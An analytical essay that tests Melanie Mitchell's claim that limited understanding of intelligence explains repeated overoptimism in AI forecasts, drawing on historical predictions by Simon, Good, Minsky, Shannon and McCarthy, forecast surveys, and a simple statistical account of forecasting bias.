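# Does limited understanding of intelligence explain repeated overoptimism in AI research?

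## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do by thinking. Several times since the 1950s, leading researchers have predicted human-level AI, a machine that can do almost anything a person can do intellectually, by a date that then passed without one. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. One explanation is that nobody had a scientific account of intelligence, so researchers could not tell how hard their goal was and underestimated it. The best-known statement of this limited-understanding explanation is *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

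### From Dartmouth to language models

The field got its name from a grant application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten men could spend two months of the next summer working on the subject at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the "major obstacle" was that nobody knew how to write programs that made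 full use of the existing machines.

For about three decades after the workshop, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which computers manipulate symbols according to explicit rules written by people. The approach carried great prestige, and four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, were AI specialists, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. But in 1966 a scientific panel reported so unfavourably on machine translation that American funding for it dried up, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised the British research council against funding any ambitious general science of machine intelligence.

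Many histories, including Mitchell's, call the years after Lighthill the first AI winter, meaning a period of disappointment and reduced funding after high expectations. Haigh doubts that this winter happened. Membership of the main American special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, so any cuts probably hurt a few famous laboratories while the rest of the field grew. If he is right, there were fewer cycles of boom and bust than most accounts describe, but just as many wrong predictions.

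The winter of the late 1980s is not in dispute. It followed large government programmes in Japan and the United States and a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers collect by interviewing human specialists. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the market for expert-system software proved unsustainable, the Pentagon's research agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and by 2010 English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

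The revival came from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simulated neurons on data. Such networks had existed for decades, but around 2010 they began to solve problems on which earlier methods had failed, because researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training techniques. Today's large language models are networks of this kind, trained first to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and then on conversation, computer code and human feedback. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) reports that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but still finds their abilities "jagged", excellent on one problem and poor on a similar one. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in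 88 hours. The columnist Gautam Mukunda points out in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that three years earlier the company was describing its models as good at grade-school math.

### Mitchell's thesis and its relatives

Mitchell states her thesis with two hedges, and they matter for everything that follows. In the abstract of the 2021 paper, limited understanding of intelligence is "one reason" for the cycles of optimism and disappointment. In the conclusion, four fallacies are "at least in part" why humanlike intelligence in machines keeps turning out harder than expected. The fallacies are assumptions that she finds common among AI researchers:

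- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at chess is a step towards a general mind (the first-step fallacy).
- Easy things are easy and hard things are hard, for machines as for people (Moravec's paradox is the observation that this is often the wrong way round).
- A program or a test has to do with the ability in its name, such as "understanding" (McDermott's term for such names is wishful mnemonics).
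- Intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

Mitchell has since softened her claim about the body. In an interview with Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though she still thought that having one makes learning more efficient.

Mitchell acknowledged in 2021 that these fallacies were not new, and that AI researchers knew them well and kept committing them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, already had a section on the "conceptual confusions" underlying confidence in the field. The AI researcher Terry Winograd took up the comparison with alchemy in 1977. He had written SHRDLU, a celebrated program that conversed in English about toy blocks on a table, and later admitted that he had carefully scripted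 its famous dialogue and that it never worked reliably even in that tiny world. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that AI researchers were "pouring together different combinations of substances and seeing what happens", without satisfactory theories. But his comparison was also hopeful, because the alchemists' practical experience produced the data from which other people could later build chemistry. On his view, a field without a theory can still do useful work, but it has no good way of knowing how far along it is.

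Mukunda has recently made a related complaint that people in AI misjudge intelligence. He argues that the heads of AI companies tacitly assume that intelligence is all one needs, so that a clever enough machine could cure every disease or destroy the world. His counterexample is the Manhattan Project, in which the Los Alamos laboratory, with its famous physicists, accounted for about 4% of the cost and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80%. But his argument concerns what great intelligence could achieve once somebody has it, so even if he is right, it doesn't help explain why Simon expected such intelligence by 1980.

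### Four premises

Mitchell does not lay her case out as a numbered argument. Put in that form, and strengthened so that it explains the failures and does not merely accompany them, it runs:

1. When researchers made the predictions, no scientific account of intelligence existed.
2. Researchers therefore judged difficulty and progress by stand-ins: how hard a task feels to people, how impressive a first success looks, what a program is called.
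3. These stand-ins mostly make the goal look nearer than it is.
4. The resulting errors, more than other causes, account for the failed predictions.

The absence of a scientific account is the best supported of these, partly because the founders admitted it. In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues suggested that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but added that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, wrote that attempts to get problem-solving out of simulated neurons had run into too many unknown links between neurons and problem-solving. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the proposers excused themselves from defending their starting point or defining its terms by calling it a conjecture, and that "artificial intelligence"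 still has no precise definition.

A missing definition of intelligence is fairly weak evidence, though, since thermometers gave useful readings long before physicists agreed on what heat is. Forecasters need to measure how far the field still has to go, so the premise is more damaging if it means they can't. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The underlying theory is also unsettled. In The Transmitter's podcast episode *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether brains compute cognition at all. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) organises its whole history of the field around the field's changing answers to what kind of thing intelligence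 is.

Some researchers plainly did fall back on stand-ins. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, offered a rule of thumb in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, engineers can probably automate it now or soon. He was judging how hard a task is for machines by how easy it is for people. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, used the size of the machine as a stand-in. He compared the number of connections in the largest networks with the number in the brain and expected "the hardware people" to close the gap. The Yale Review essay adds another stand-in, scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

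Mitchell mostly does not show that the people who gave dates arrived at them in this way. Her quotations illustrate habits of thought, while the famous dated forecasts appear in a separate part of the paper, without the reasoning behind them. Simon comes closest to linking the two, because he gave a date and also held that everything of interest in cognition happens on timescales longer than 100 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. An estimate based on that view would leave out seeing and recognising.

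The argument depends on the premise about direction more than it seems to. Ignorance alone would make some forecasts too early and others too late. Mitchell uses "overconfidence" and "over-optimism" almost interchangeably, but they are different faults. Overconfidence is stating a prediction with more certainty than the evidence allows, whichever way it errs. Overoptimism is predicting that something will come sooner or more easily than it does. A researcher who has no measure of progress and doesn't notice will be overconfident, but will be overoptimistic only if the stand-ins for that measure make the goal look closer or easier than it is, which they may not always do. For example, someone who judged difficulty by human effort would have expected a Millennium Prize problem to be among the last things AI solved.

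The last premise, that these errors outweigh other causes, goes beyond Mitchell's paper, which does not compare its explanation with others. One obvious alternative is the need for funding. Early AI depended on a few rich sponsors, and Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the field's health rested on persuading them that spectacular success was just around the corner. Even a researcher who knew exactly how hard the problem was would have had this reason to promise a lot.

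### Failed predictions and hard research

The claim that AI was hard because nobody understood intelligence is separate from the claim that the predictions failed for that reason. If a goal takes $T$ years and a forecaster allows $F$ years, the forecast is overoptimistic when $F < T$. Limited understanding can raise $T$, since researchers without a theory have to try one method after another, and it can also lower $F$, through the stand-ins. Only the effect on $F$ is a misjudgement, because no prediction fails if everybody expects $T$ to be as large as it is.

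In his part of the Dartmouth proposal, Rochester described two ways to get originality out of a machine, either by copying the brain's method or by writing programs for a class of problems that demand originality. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but he would not guess "how many years or generations it would take". He understood intelligence no better than his co-authors did, yet he made no forecast that could fail.

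Mitchell attributes deep learning's advance to data, chips and training methods rather than to a theory of intelligence. Progress since then is strong evidence against the view that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build very capable machines. Mitchell claims only that better understanding would help researchers to make progress and to assess it. But this progress is no evidence that Simon's generation had a sound basis for the dates it predicted for machine intelligence.

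### How strong a claim?

The claim that limited understanding caused the overoptimism can mean that it was a contributing cause, that it was the main cause, or that the errors would not have happened without it. Each version needs different evidence, so people who argue about Mitchell's thesis can easily misunderstand each other.

To show that limited understanding contributed to overoptimism, we need forecasts in which the forecaster clearly bases a date on a stand-in, and some reason to think the stand-in made the date earlier. A few well-documented cases would be enough. Mitchell hedges her claim, so she needs to show only this, and her quotations provide much of the evidence.

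Calling limited understanding the main cause requires comparing AI with projects that had similar sponsors and publicity but whose goals rested on settled science. If their forecasts missed by as much, limited understanding would explain little. Haigh makes a rough comparison of this sort. Promoters of computer graphics, databases and scientific computing were also too optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s, but those fields eventually met and surpassed the predictions, while symbolic AI never delivered what Simon had promised. Optimism was general in computing, which suggests causes unrelated to intelligence. However, the scale of the miss was peculiar to AI, which could reflect limited understanding or some other feature specific to AI, such as problems that are intractable in a strict mathematical sense.

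The claim that the errors would not have happened without limited understanding of intelligence implies that forecasters with a good account of intelligence would have got the dates about right. This claim risks being true by definition, since every wrong forecast about a technology involves not knowing something about it. To be substantial, it has to concern missing knowledge of intelligence in particular, rather than of the price of computing or how long funders would wait. Establishing the claim would not show that limited understanding was the main cause, just as oxygen is necessary for every house fire but investigators rarely list it as the cause.

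One clear case of an overoptimistic AI forecast that failed for some other reason would refute this version of the claim, and expert systems may be such a case. Mitchell blames their failure on brittleness, which arose because the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common sense that the programs lacked. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, emphasizes maintenance. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. A theory of intelligence would not obviously have helped buyers predict this staffing cost. But the two accounts may describe the same problem, since rules that cannot adapt to new situations need people to keep adapting them.

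## How often AI researchers were too optimistic

To explain overoptimism in AI, we first need to know how many researchers were overoptimistic, when, and about what. Some of the familiar quotations are overoptimistic, some are overconfident, and some are publicity, worded by a sponsor or a reporter to impress the public. Mitchell's earliest example is publicity. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected its new "perceptron", an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The story gives no date for this, and it is better evidence of what the Navy told reporters than of what researchers believed.

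Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, traced many early forecasts to their original sources and read them in context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate some of the best-known forecasts from those years.

### The famous forecasts in context

In a 1957 talk, Simon said that machines already thought, learned and created, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but in the same talk he predicted that other advances, including a computer chess champion, would come within ten years, so he probably meant decades rather than centuries.

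Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years seems to have been as overoptimistic as its reputation. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon clearly meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can keep a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave him the typing. Simon himself separated what machines could do from what would make economic sense, putting "technologically" in front of the forecast and "economically" in front of the qualification. Other remarks of his from 1960, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, also suggest that he meant human-level AI. He expected machines to be technically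 able to replace people in every function in organizations in "much less than 25 years", and to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade.

Simon also thought machines would be slowest to replace people in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. He expected more of the workforce to become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives elephants) and less of it to be scientists and executives. This is close to Moravec's paradox, which was stated decades later. Simon neglected perception in his theory of thinking, but he did not simply assume that whatever people find easy is easy for machines. Because he got the order of difficulty partly right, a mistaken order cannot fully explain why his dates were so wrong.

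I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, went further than Simon and forecast machines that would surpass people. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years). The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962.

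Of all the early forecasts, Good's from 1962 probably fits the limited-understanding explanation best, and its reasoning is unusually explicit. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts, so he plainly wasn't misled by machines that played board games. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a further "small percentage increase" in cost would produce a baby Newton. Good treated the difference between a lizard and Newton as a matter of expense, without any theory of what separates them, and gave a date a few sentences later. But he offered the date only "for what it is worth" and did not derive it from the comparison with the lizard.

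Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was more cautious in 1961 than people remember. He said that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime. He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong by the late 1990s, and he was overconfident as well as overoptimistic. Just before the forecast, he listed what he called the beginnings, which were machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. He did not say that he had derived his forecast from this list, but listing a few early successes and then predicting a solution within a generation looks very much like the first-step fallacy.

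Minsky may never have made the most extravagant forecast attributed to him. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and according to one of the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that his group was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. And Minsky protested as soon as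 the article appeared, before the forecast could have failed and embarrassed him. Darrach wrote that other researchers had told him "give us 15 years", but that quotation comes from the same article. The Minsky quotation is better treated as publicity than as a researcher's forecast.

### What their colleagues expected

Many people who knew these optimists disagreed with them. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of the AI programs of the day. John McCarthy, by then one of the field's leaders, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky added that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) Minsky was willing to bet that the machine could eventually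 read handwriting faster than people do. Pierce replied that these were nice bets and asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was on the same panel. He described a friend's chart that placed computer scientists on a spectrum, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers already did something close to thinking. Shannon put Pierce, the sceptic, near the centre.

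The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a survey that Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published in 1973. The historian Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, traces it to a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, where Michie gave the participants a questionnaire. He asked them when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years. He also sent the survey to 67 British and American computer scientists who, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, worked in or near machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected such machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

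The people Michie surveyed were far less optimistic than Simon. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median answer was fifty years, further off than in almost every survey of the next four decades. The survey apparently offered only five options, so somebody who expected 35 years may have ticked fifty. No machine matched an adult's general intelligence by 2022, so most of the answers were too early, though fifty years was a much smaller mistake than twenty. Michie apparently did not ask how sure people were, so the survey is evidence about overoptimism but not about overconfidence. Researchers had also seen several hopes fail in the sixteen years between Dartmouth and the survey, so it doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1958.

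The early field's reputation for overoptimism comes partly from whom later writers quote. Grace counts 63 answers to Michie's question about dates, but only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts. Writers who rely on individual quotations draw on those eleven and miss the 63. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no predictions of how fast the field would move, and suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it than enthusiasts did. Moderate forecasts also make dull quotations, so few histories of AI hype use them. In 1960, for example, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners before then, and added that the fifteen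 "may be 10 or 500".

More recent data shows the same bias. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares forecasts that people volunteered in public with the answers that similar groups gave in surveys. The survey dates were roughly a decade later, although the categories are rough and individual comparisons ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later. People with exciting forecasts are presumably keener to announce them. Mitchell's examples of 1960s optimism, which come from Simon, Shannon and Minsky, therefore show that leading figures were overoptimistic, but not that the field as a whole was. The leaders' overoptimism still matters because they ran the laboratories and spoke to sponsors.

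### After 1973

According to all the histories Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun by the early to mid-1970s to see how hard human-level AI would be. After that, few experts discussed it as something that might arrive within a decade or two. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992 in the collection of forecasts he examined. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. In all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain.

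The boom of the early 1980s was a different sort of episode. Investors and companies were excited about expert systems, which did narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The historian Daniel Crevier recalled that broad artificial intelligence still seemed many years away, while programs that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task seemed close. Fortune magazine opened a 1982 article by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but went on to warn about the first-step fallacy and describe most researchers as cautious. The phrase "AI winter" came from worried insiders. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott, the Yale professor who had coined "wishful mnemonic", described a scenario in which the money disappeared and everybody renamed their projects. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, the name alluded to the nuclear winter that scientists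 were then debating.

Narrow and general ambitions were not always clearly separate. The US Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 promised self-driving military vehicles, and according to Haigh it assumed that existing methods for vision and language would be ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved. That assumption underestimated how hard vision and language understanding are, even if nobody had promised a machine with an adult's intelligence. This example supports Mitchell's account better than the market for expert-system software does.

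Selective memory may also have shaped accounts of the earlier winter of the 1970s, which Haigh doubts. The few famous laboratories that probably suffered most were the ones whose researchers gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the British research council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, so the report was hardly a neutral verdict on the field's forecasts. Powell, too, calls the "AI winters" label simplistic, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" in his own history.

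Researchers could be disappointed even when there was no AI winter. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered that AI was in "explosive growth" when he arrived at MIT in 1974. When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations.

If Muehlhauser's reading is right, leading researchers went through one long period of severe overoptimism about human-level AI, from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and one boom with more limited aims. That is less repetition than the usual talk of cycles suggests. It is also a problem for the simplest version of the limited-understanding explanation. Nobody discovered a scientific theory of intelligence in the 1970s, yet researchers stopped making forecasts like Simon's and much of the overoptimism went away, apparently because people had seen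 their methods fail on larger problems. The lack of a theory may have been necessary for the early errors, but it was clearly not enough to keep causing them.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, by which he meant a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. Where a forecaster gave a range, he took the middle.

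Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, but many forecasts put human-level AI about the same number of years ahead. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

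A forecast that is always about twenty years away is not tracking progress. We would expect this if researchers could not measure how far they still had to go, so the cluster is some evidence for the argument's second premise, that they relied on stand-ins. Armstrong and Sotala also mention a less flattering explanation that fits the cluster equally well. Twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, and far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's current career.

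Armstrong and Sotala also give a more general reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but people who predict human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", work that needs only money and effort, from "insight", which requires new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well, particularly on projects that aren't their own. Nobody can say when an insight will come, especially when researchers don't know which insights they are missing. This is close to Mitchell's explanation, but it explains only why forecasts are unreliable, not why they are too early.

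The paper's most quoted result, that experts did no better than anybody else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, not whether the forecaster was an expert. One of the eight possible answers was "expert authority", roughly meaning an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. That column had 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts. So Armstrong and Sotala had compared bare appeals to authority with everything else, and Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

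Armstrong then used an edited version of the data to recalculate the distances for four groups. AGI researchers here are people who work expressly on artificial general intelligence, while most AI researchers work on particular problems.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
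| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, as Armstrong stressed. He still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But other AI researchers were only half as likely as AGI researchers to choose that range, and almost three times as likely to expect a wait of more than 75 years. Neither group had a theory of intelligence, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference between them. One plausible reason is self-selection, since people who think general intelligence is within reach have more reason to spend a career on it.

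The collection is also weaker evidence of changes over time than its six-decade span suggests. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't really about general AI, then added a few forecasts, for a total of 65. Most of these date from the same twenty-year period. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had connections to that circle of futurists and might have found different forecasts elsewhere.

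One result does support the traditional picture. The six earliest predictions all put AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability that all six would fall below it would be $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%. People who volunteered forecasts in those years therefore seem to have been more optimistic than those who did so later, not just more likely to be quoted than colleagues who made no forecasts.

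### What forecasters said about their own ignorance

The founders of AI admitted that they could not explain how people think. According to the AI historian Harvey Newquist, whom Muehlhauser quotes, most of them at first saw this as a minor problem that they would overcome within a few years. If Newquist is right, their early forecasts were too optimistic partly because they underestimated how long it would take to understand human thinking.

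Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, reach a similar view of the Dartmouth proposal. They find that the proposal, read in full, is a sensible plan from people with a record of building simple models of complicated problems and then improving them. Nobody in 1955 had strong grounds for thinking that this approach would fail for English when it had worked for advanced mathematics. They think the group's mistake was to assume that, because it could capture part of its informal understanding of certain concepts in a formal model, it could capture all of it. Human words in the models then gave "an illusion of understanding". This is a reconstruction, and they admit that the proposers may not have reasoned this way.

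Shannon's case is more puzzling. On the 1961 panel, he explained that a computer can imitate any machine that can be described completely and exactly, but that nobody could describe the brain that way because people did not know its circuitry in detail, or even how its individual components worked. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, and that designing it could require "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

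Yet Mitchell quotes Shannon as confidently expecting, in 1961, something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. The sentence comes from *The Thinking Machine*, a CBS television programme made for MIT's centennial. CBS broadcast it on 26 October 1960, according to the essay *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (2025), so the remark dates from 1960 at the latest and came before the panel. The transcript identifies the speaker only as "Scientist 2". MIT's description of the film, *The Thinking Machine*, lists Shannon among the scientists who appear in it, so the attribution is plausible but not certain.

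It would be unwise to rely much on the television sentence promising robots, because the speaker may not be Shannon, though it appears close to Simon's forecast in Mitchell's paper. If Shannon did say it, he promised robots despite understanding exactly why nobody could specify a brain. That would show that knowing about one's ignorance doesn't prevent optimism, at least on television. If someone else said it, Shannon doesn't belong among the optimists and is instead an example of a researcher whose awareness of what he didn't know made him cautious. His signed writings suggest that he was cautious.

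McCarthy's case is clearer, because he seems to have changed his mind. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1972 McCarthy was saying it might take five years or five hundred. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he estimated would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. In slides for a much later talk, he still answered "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and thought fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary.

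A range from 5 to 500 years is of little use to a funder, but it is neither overoptimistic nor overconfident. McCarthy widened his forecast because he had come to believe that the field was missing basic ideas he could not identify, not because he had found out what intelligence is. This suggests a more exact version of the limited-understanding explanation, in which forecasts were too early because researchers did not realise how much they still had to discover. The evidence for McCarthy's earlier view is weak, however. Moravec was writing twenty-five years after the event, and McCarthy's own testimony dates from 2006, when he said that Dartmouth had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

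## Difficulty: why ignorance would produce optimism and not random error

Ignorance alone would make some forecasts too early and others too late, but Simon, Good and Minsky all forecast too early. If limited understanding of intelligence explains their overoptimism, something in the way people guess at what they don't know must bias their forecasts toward earlier dates.

Statisticians distinguish random error, which scatters forecasts around the true value, from bias, which pushes them in one direction. Suppose a project will take 40 years. Four forecasters who answer 10, 30, 50 and 70 years have a lot of random error but no bias, because their average is right. Four who answer 8, 9, 11 and 12 agree closely, but their average is 10, so they have a bias of 30 years. Asking more people averages out random error but not a bias they all share.

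### Eight early forecasts out of eight

Counting the misses looks like an easy way to detect bias. Imagine that eight people forecast human-level AI, that each is as likely to be late as early, and that their errors are independent, so that one person's error gives no clue to another's. The probability that all eight are too early is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{256},$$

or about 0.4%. Anyone who found eight early forecasts out of eight would be right to suspect a bias, if those assumptions held.

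These assumptions don't hold for AI. The early forecasters belonged to a small field and had seen the same few programs. If the eight form two groups, and everyone in a group shares one view, there are only two independent errors, and the probability that all eight forecasts are too early by chance rises to one in four. Selective quotation is a bigger problem. Among 63 unbiased forecasts, the number in Michie's survey, about 31 would be too early, and a historian could easily find eight embarrassing ones to quote.

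Even a complete and independent sample of forecasts would currently make forecasters look too optimistic. A forecast proves too early if its date passes without human-level AI, but nobody can show that a forecast was too late until human-level AI exists. Until then, every forecast with a known outcome was too early, however good the forecasters were.

A fairer check is to take everyone who answered at one time and calculate the share whose forecasts have already proved too early. About six in ten of Michie's 63 respondents expected adult-level intelligence within fifty years, a period that ended in 2022. Unbiased forecasters would be too early about half the time, and six in ten is not much more than half in a group that small. But that share is a minimum, because some of the other respondents may also prove too early. For the field's leaders, the size of the error is better evidence than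 the number of errors. Simon allowed twenty years in 1960, and more than three times as long has passed.

### Parts that nobody has listed

Ignorance can produce a bias if it consists of overlooking work. Suppose that a machine needs 20 parts, that each takes two years, and that engineers must build them in sequence because each depends on the one before. A researcher sees only 5 of the 20. She estimates 5 × 2 = 10 years, and the truth is 20 × 2 = 40. She made no mistake about any part she knew of. In general, if she sees $k$ of $n$ parts and each takes $d$ years, the ratio of her forecast $F$ to the true time $T$ is

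$$\frac{F}{T} = \frac{kd}{nd} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

A researcher who sees a quarter of a project's parts will estimate a quarter of the time it needs. The error goes in one direction because an overlooked part can only lengthen the project.

Under other assumptions, the bias shrinks or reverses. If twenty teams could build all the parts at once, the project would take two years whether she had noticed 5 parts or 20. If she remembers from earlier projects that she usually notices a quarter of the work, she can multiply by four and reach forty years without identifying any of the missing parts. McCarthy made a looser allowance of this kind when he included future Einsteins in his estimate.

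She may also list parts that the machine doesn't need. If she expects to write 30 parts by hand, at two years each, she forecasts 60 years. But if a general method that takes ten years to develop replaces 25 of those parts, the project takes 5 × 2 + 10 = 20 years. Deep learning had a similar effect, since networks learned from data much of what programmers had expected to write as rules. Unlisted parts therefore explain overoptimism only where researchers overlook more work than they needlessly add, and don't allow extra time for what they overlook.

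*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports some experimental evidence that people feel they understand something less when they have to think about its mechanism. One proposed reason is that people swap a hard question for an easier one. Somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and people who can do that may feel they know how the speaker works. Similarly, people who can see may feel they have some idea of how seeing works.

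### Work that nobody notices

Mitchell suggests that the overlooked work is what people do without noticing. When someone looks down a street, her brain has to separate objects from their background, judge distances and recognise faces, but she experiences only the street. If she estimates difficulty from the effort she feels, she will judge seeing to be almost effortless and long division to be hard. Minsky held instead that "easy things are hard", and he thought that people are generally least aware of what their minds do best.

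The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for the paradox named after him in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Animals needed perception and movement to survive, and over about a billion years they evolved large and efficient machinery for both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, which is too recent for people to have become good at it. A machine therefore has to do much more to match people at seeing than at logic. On this view, logic seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

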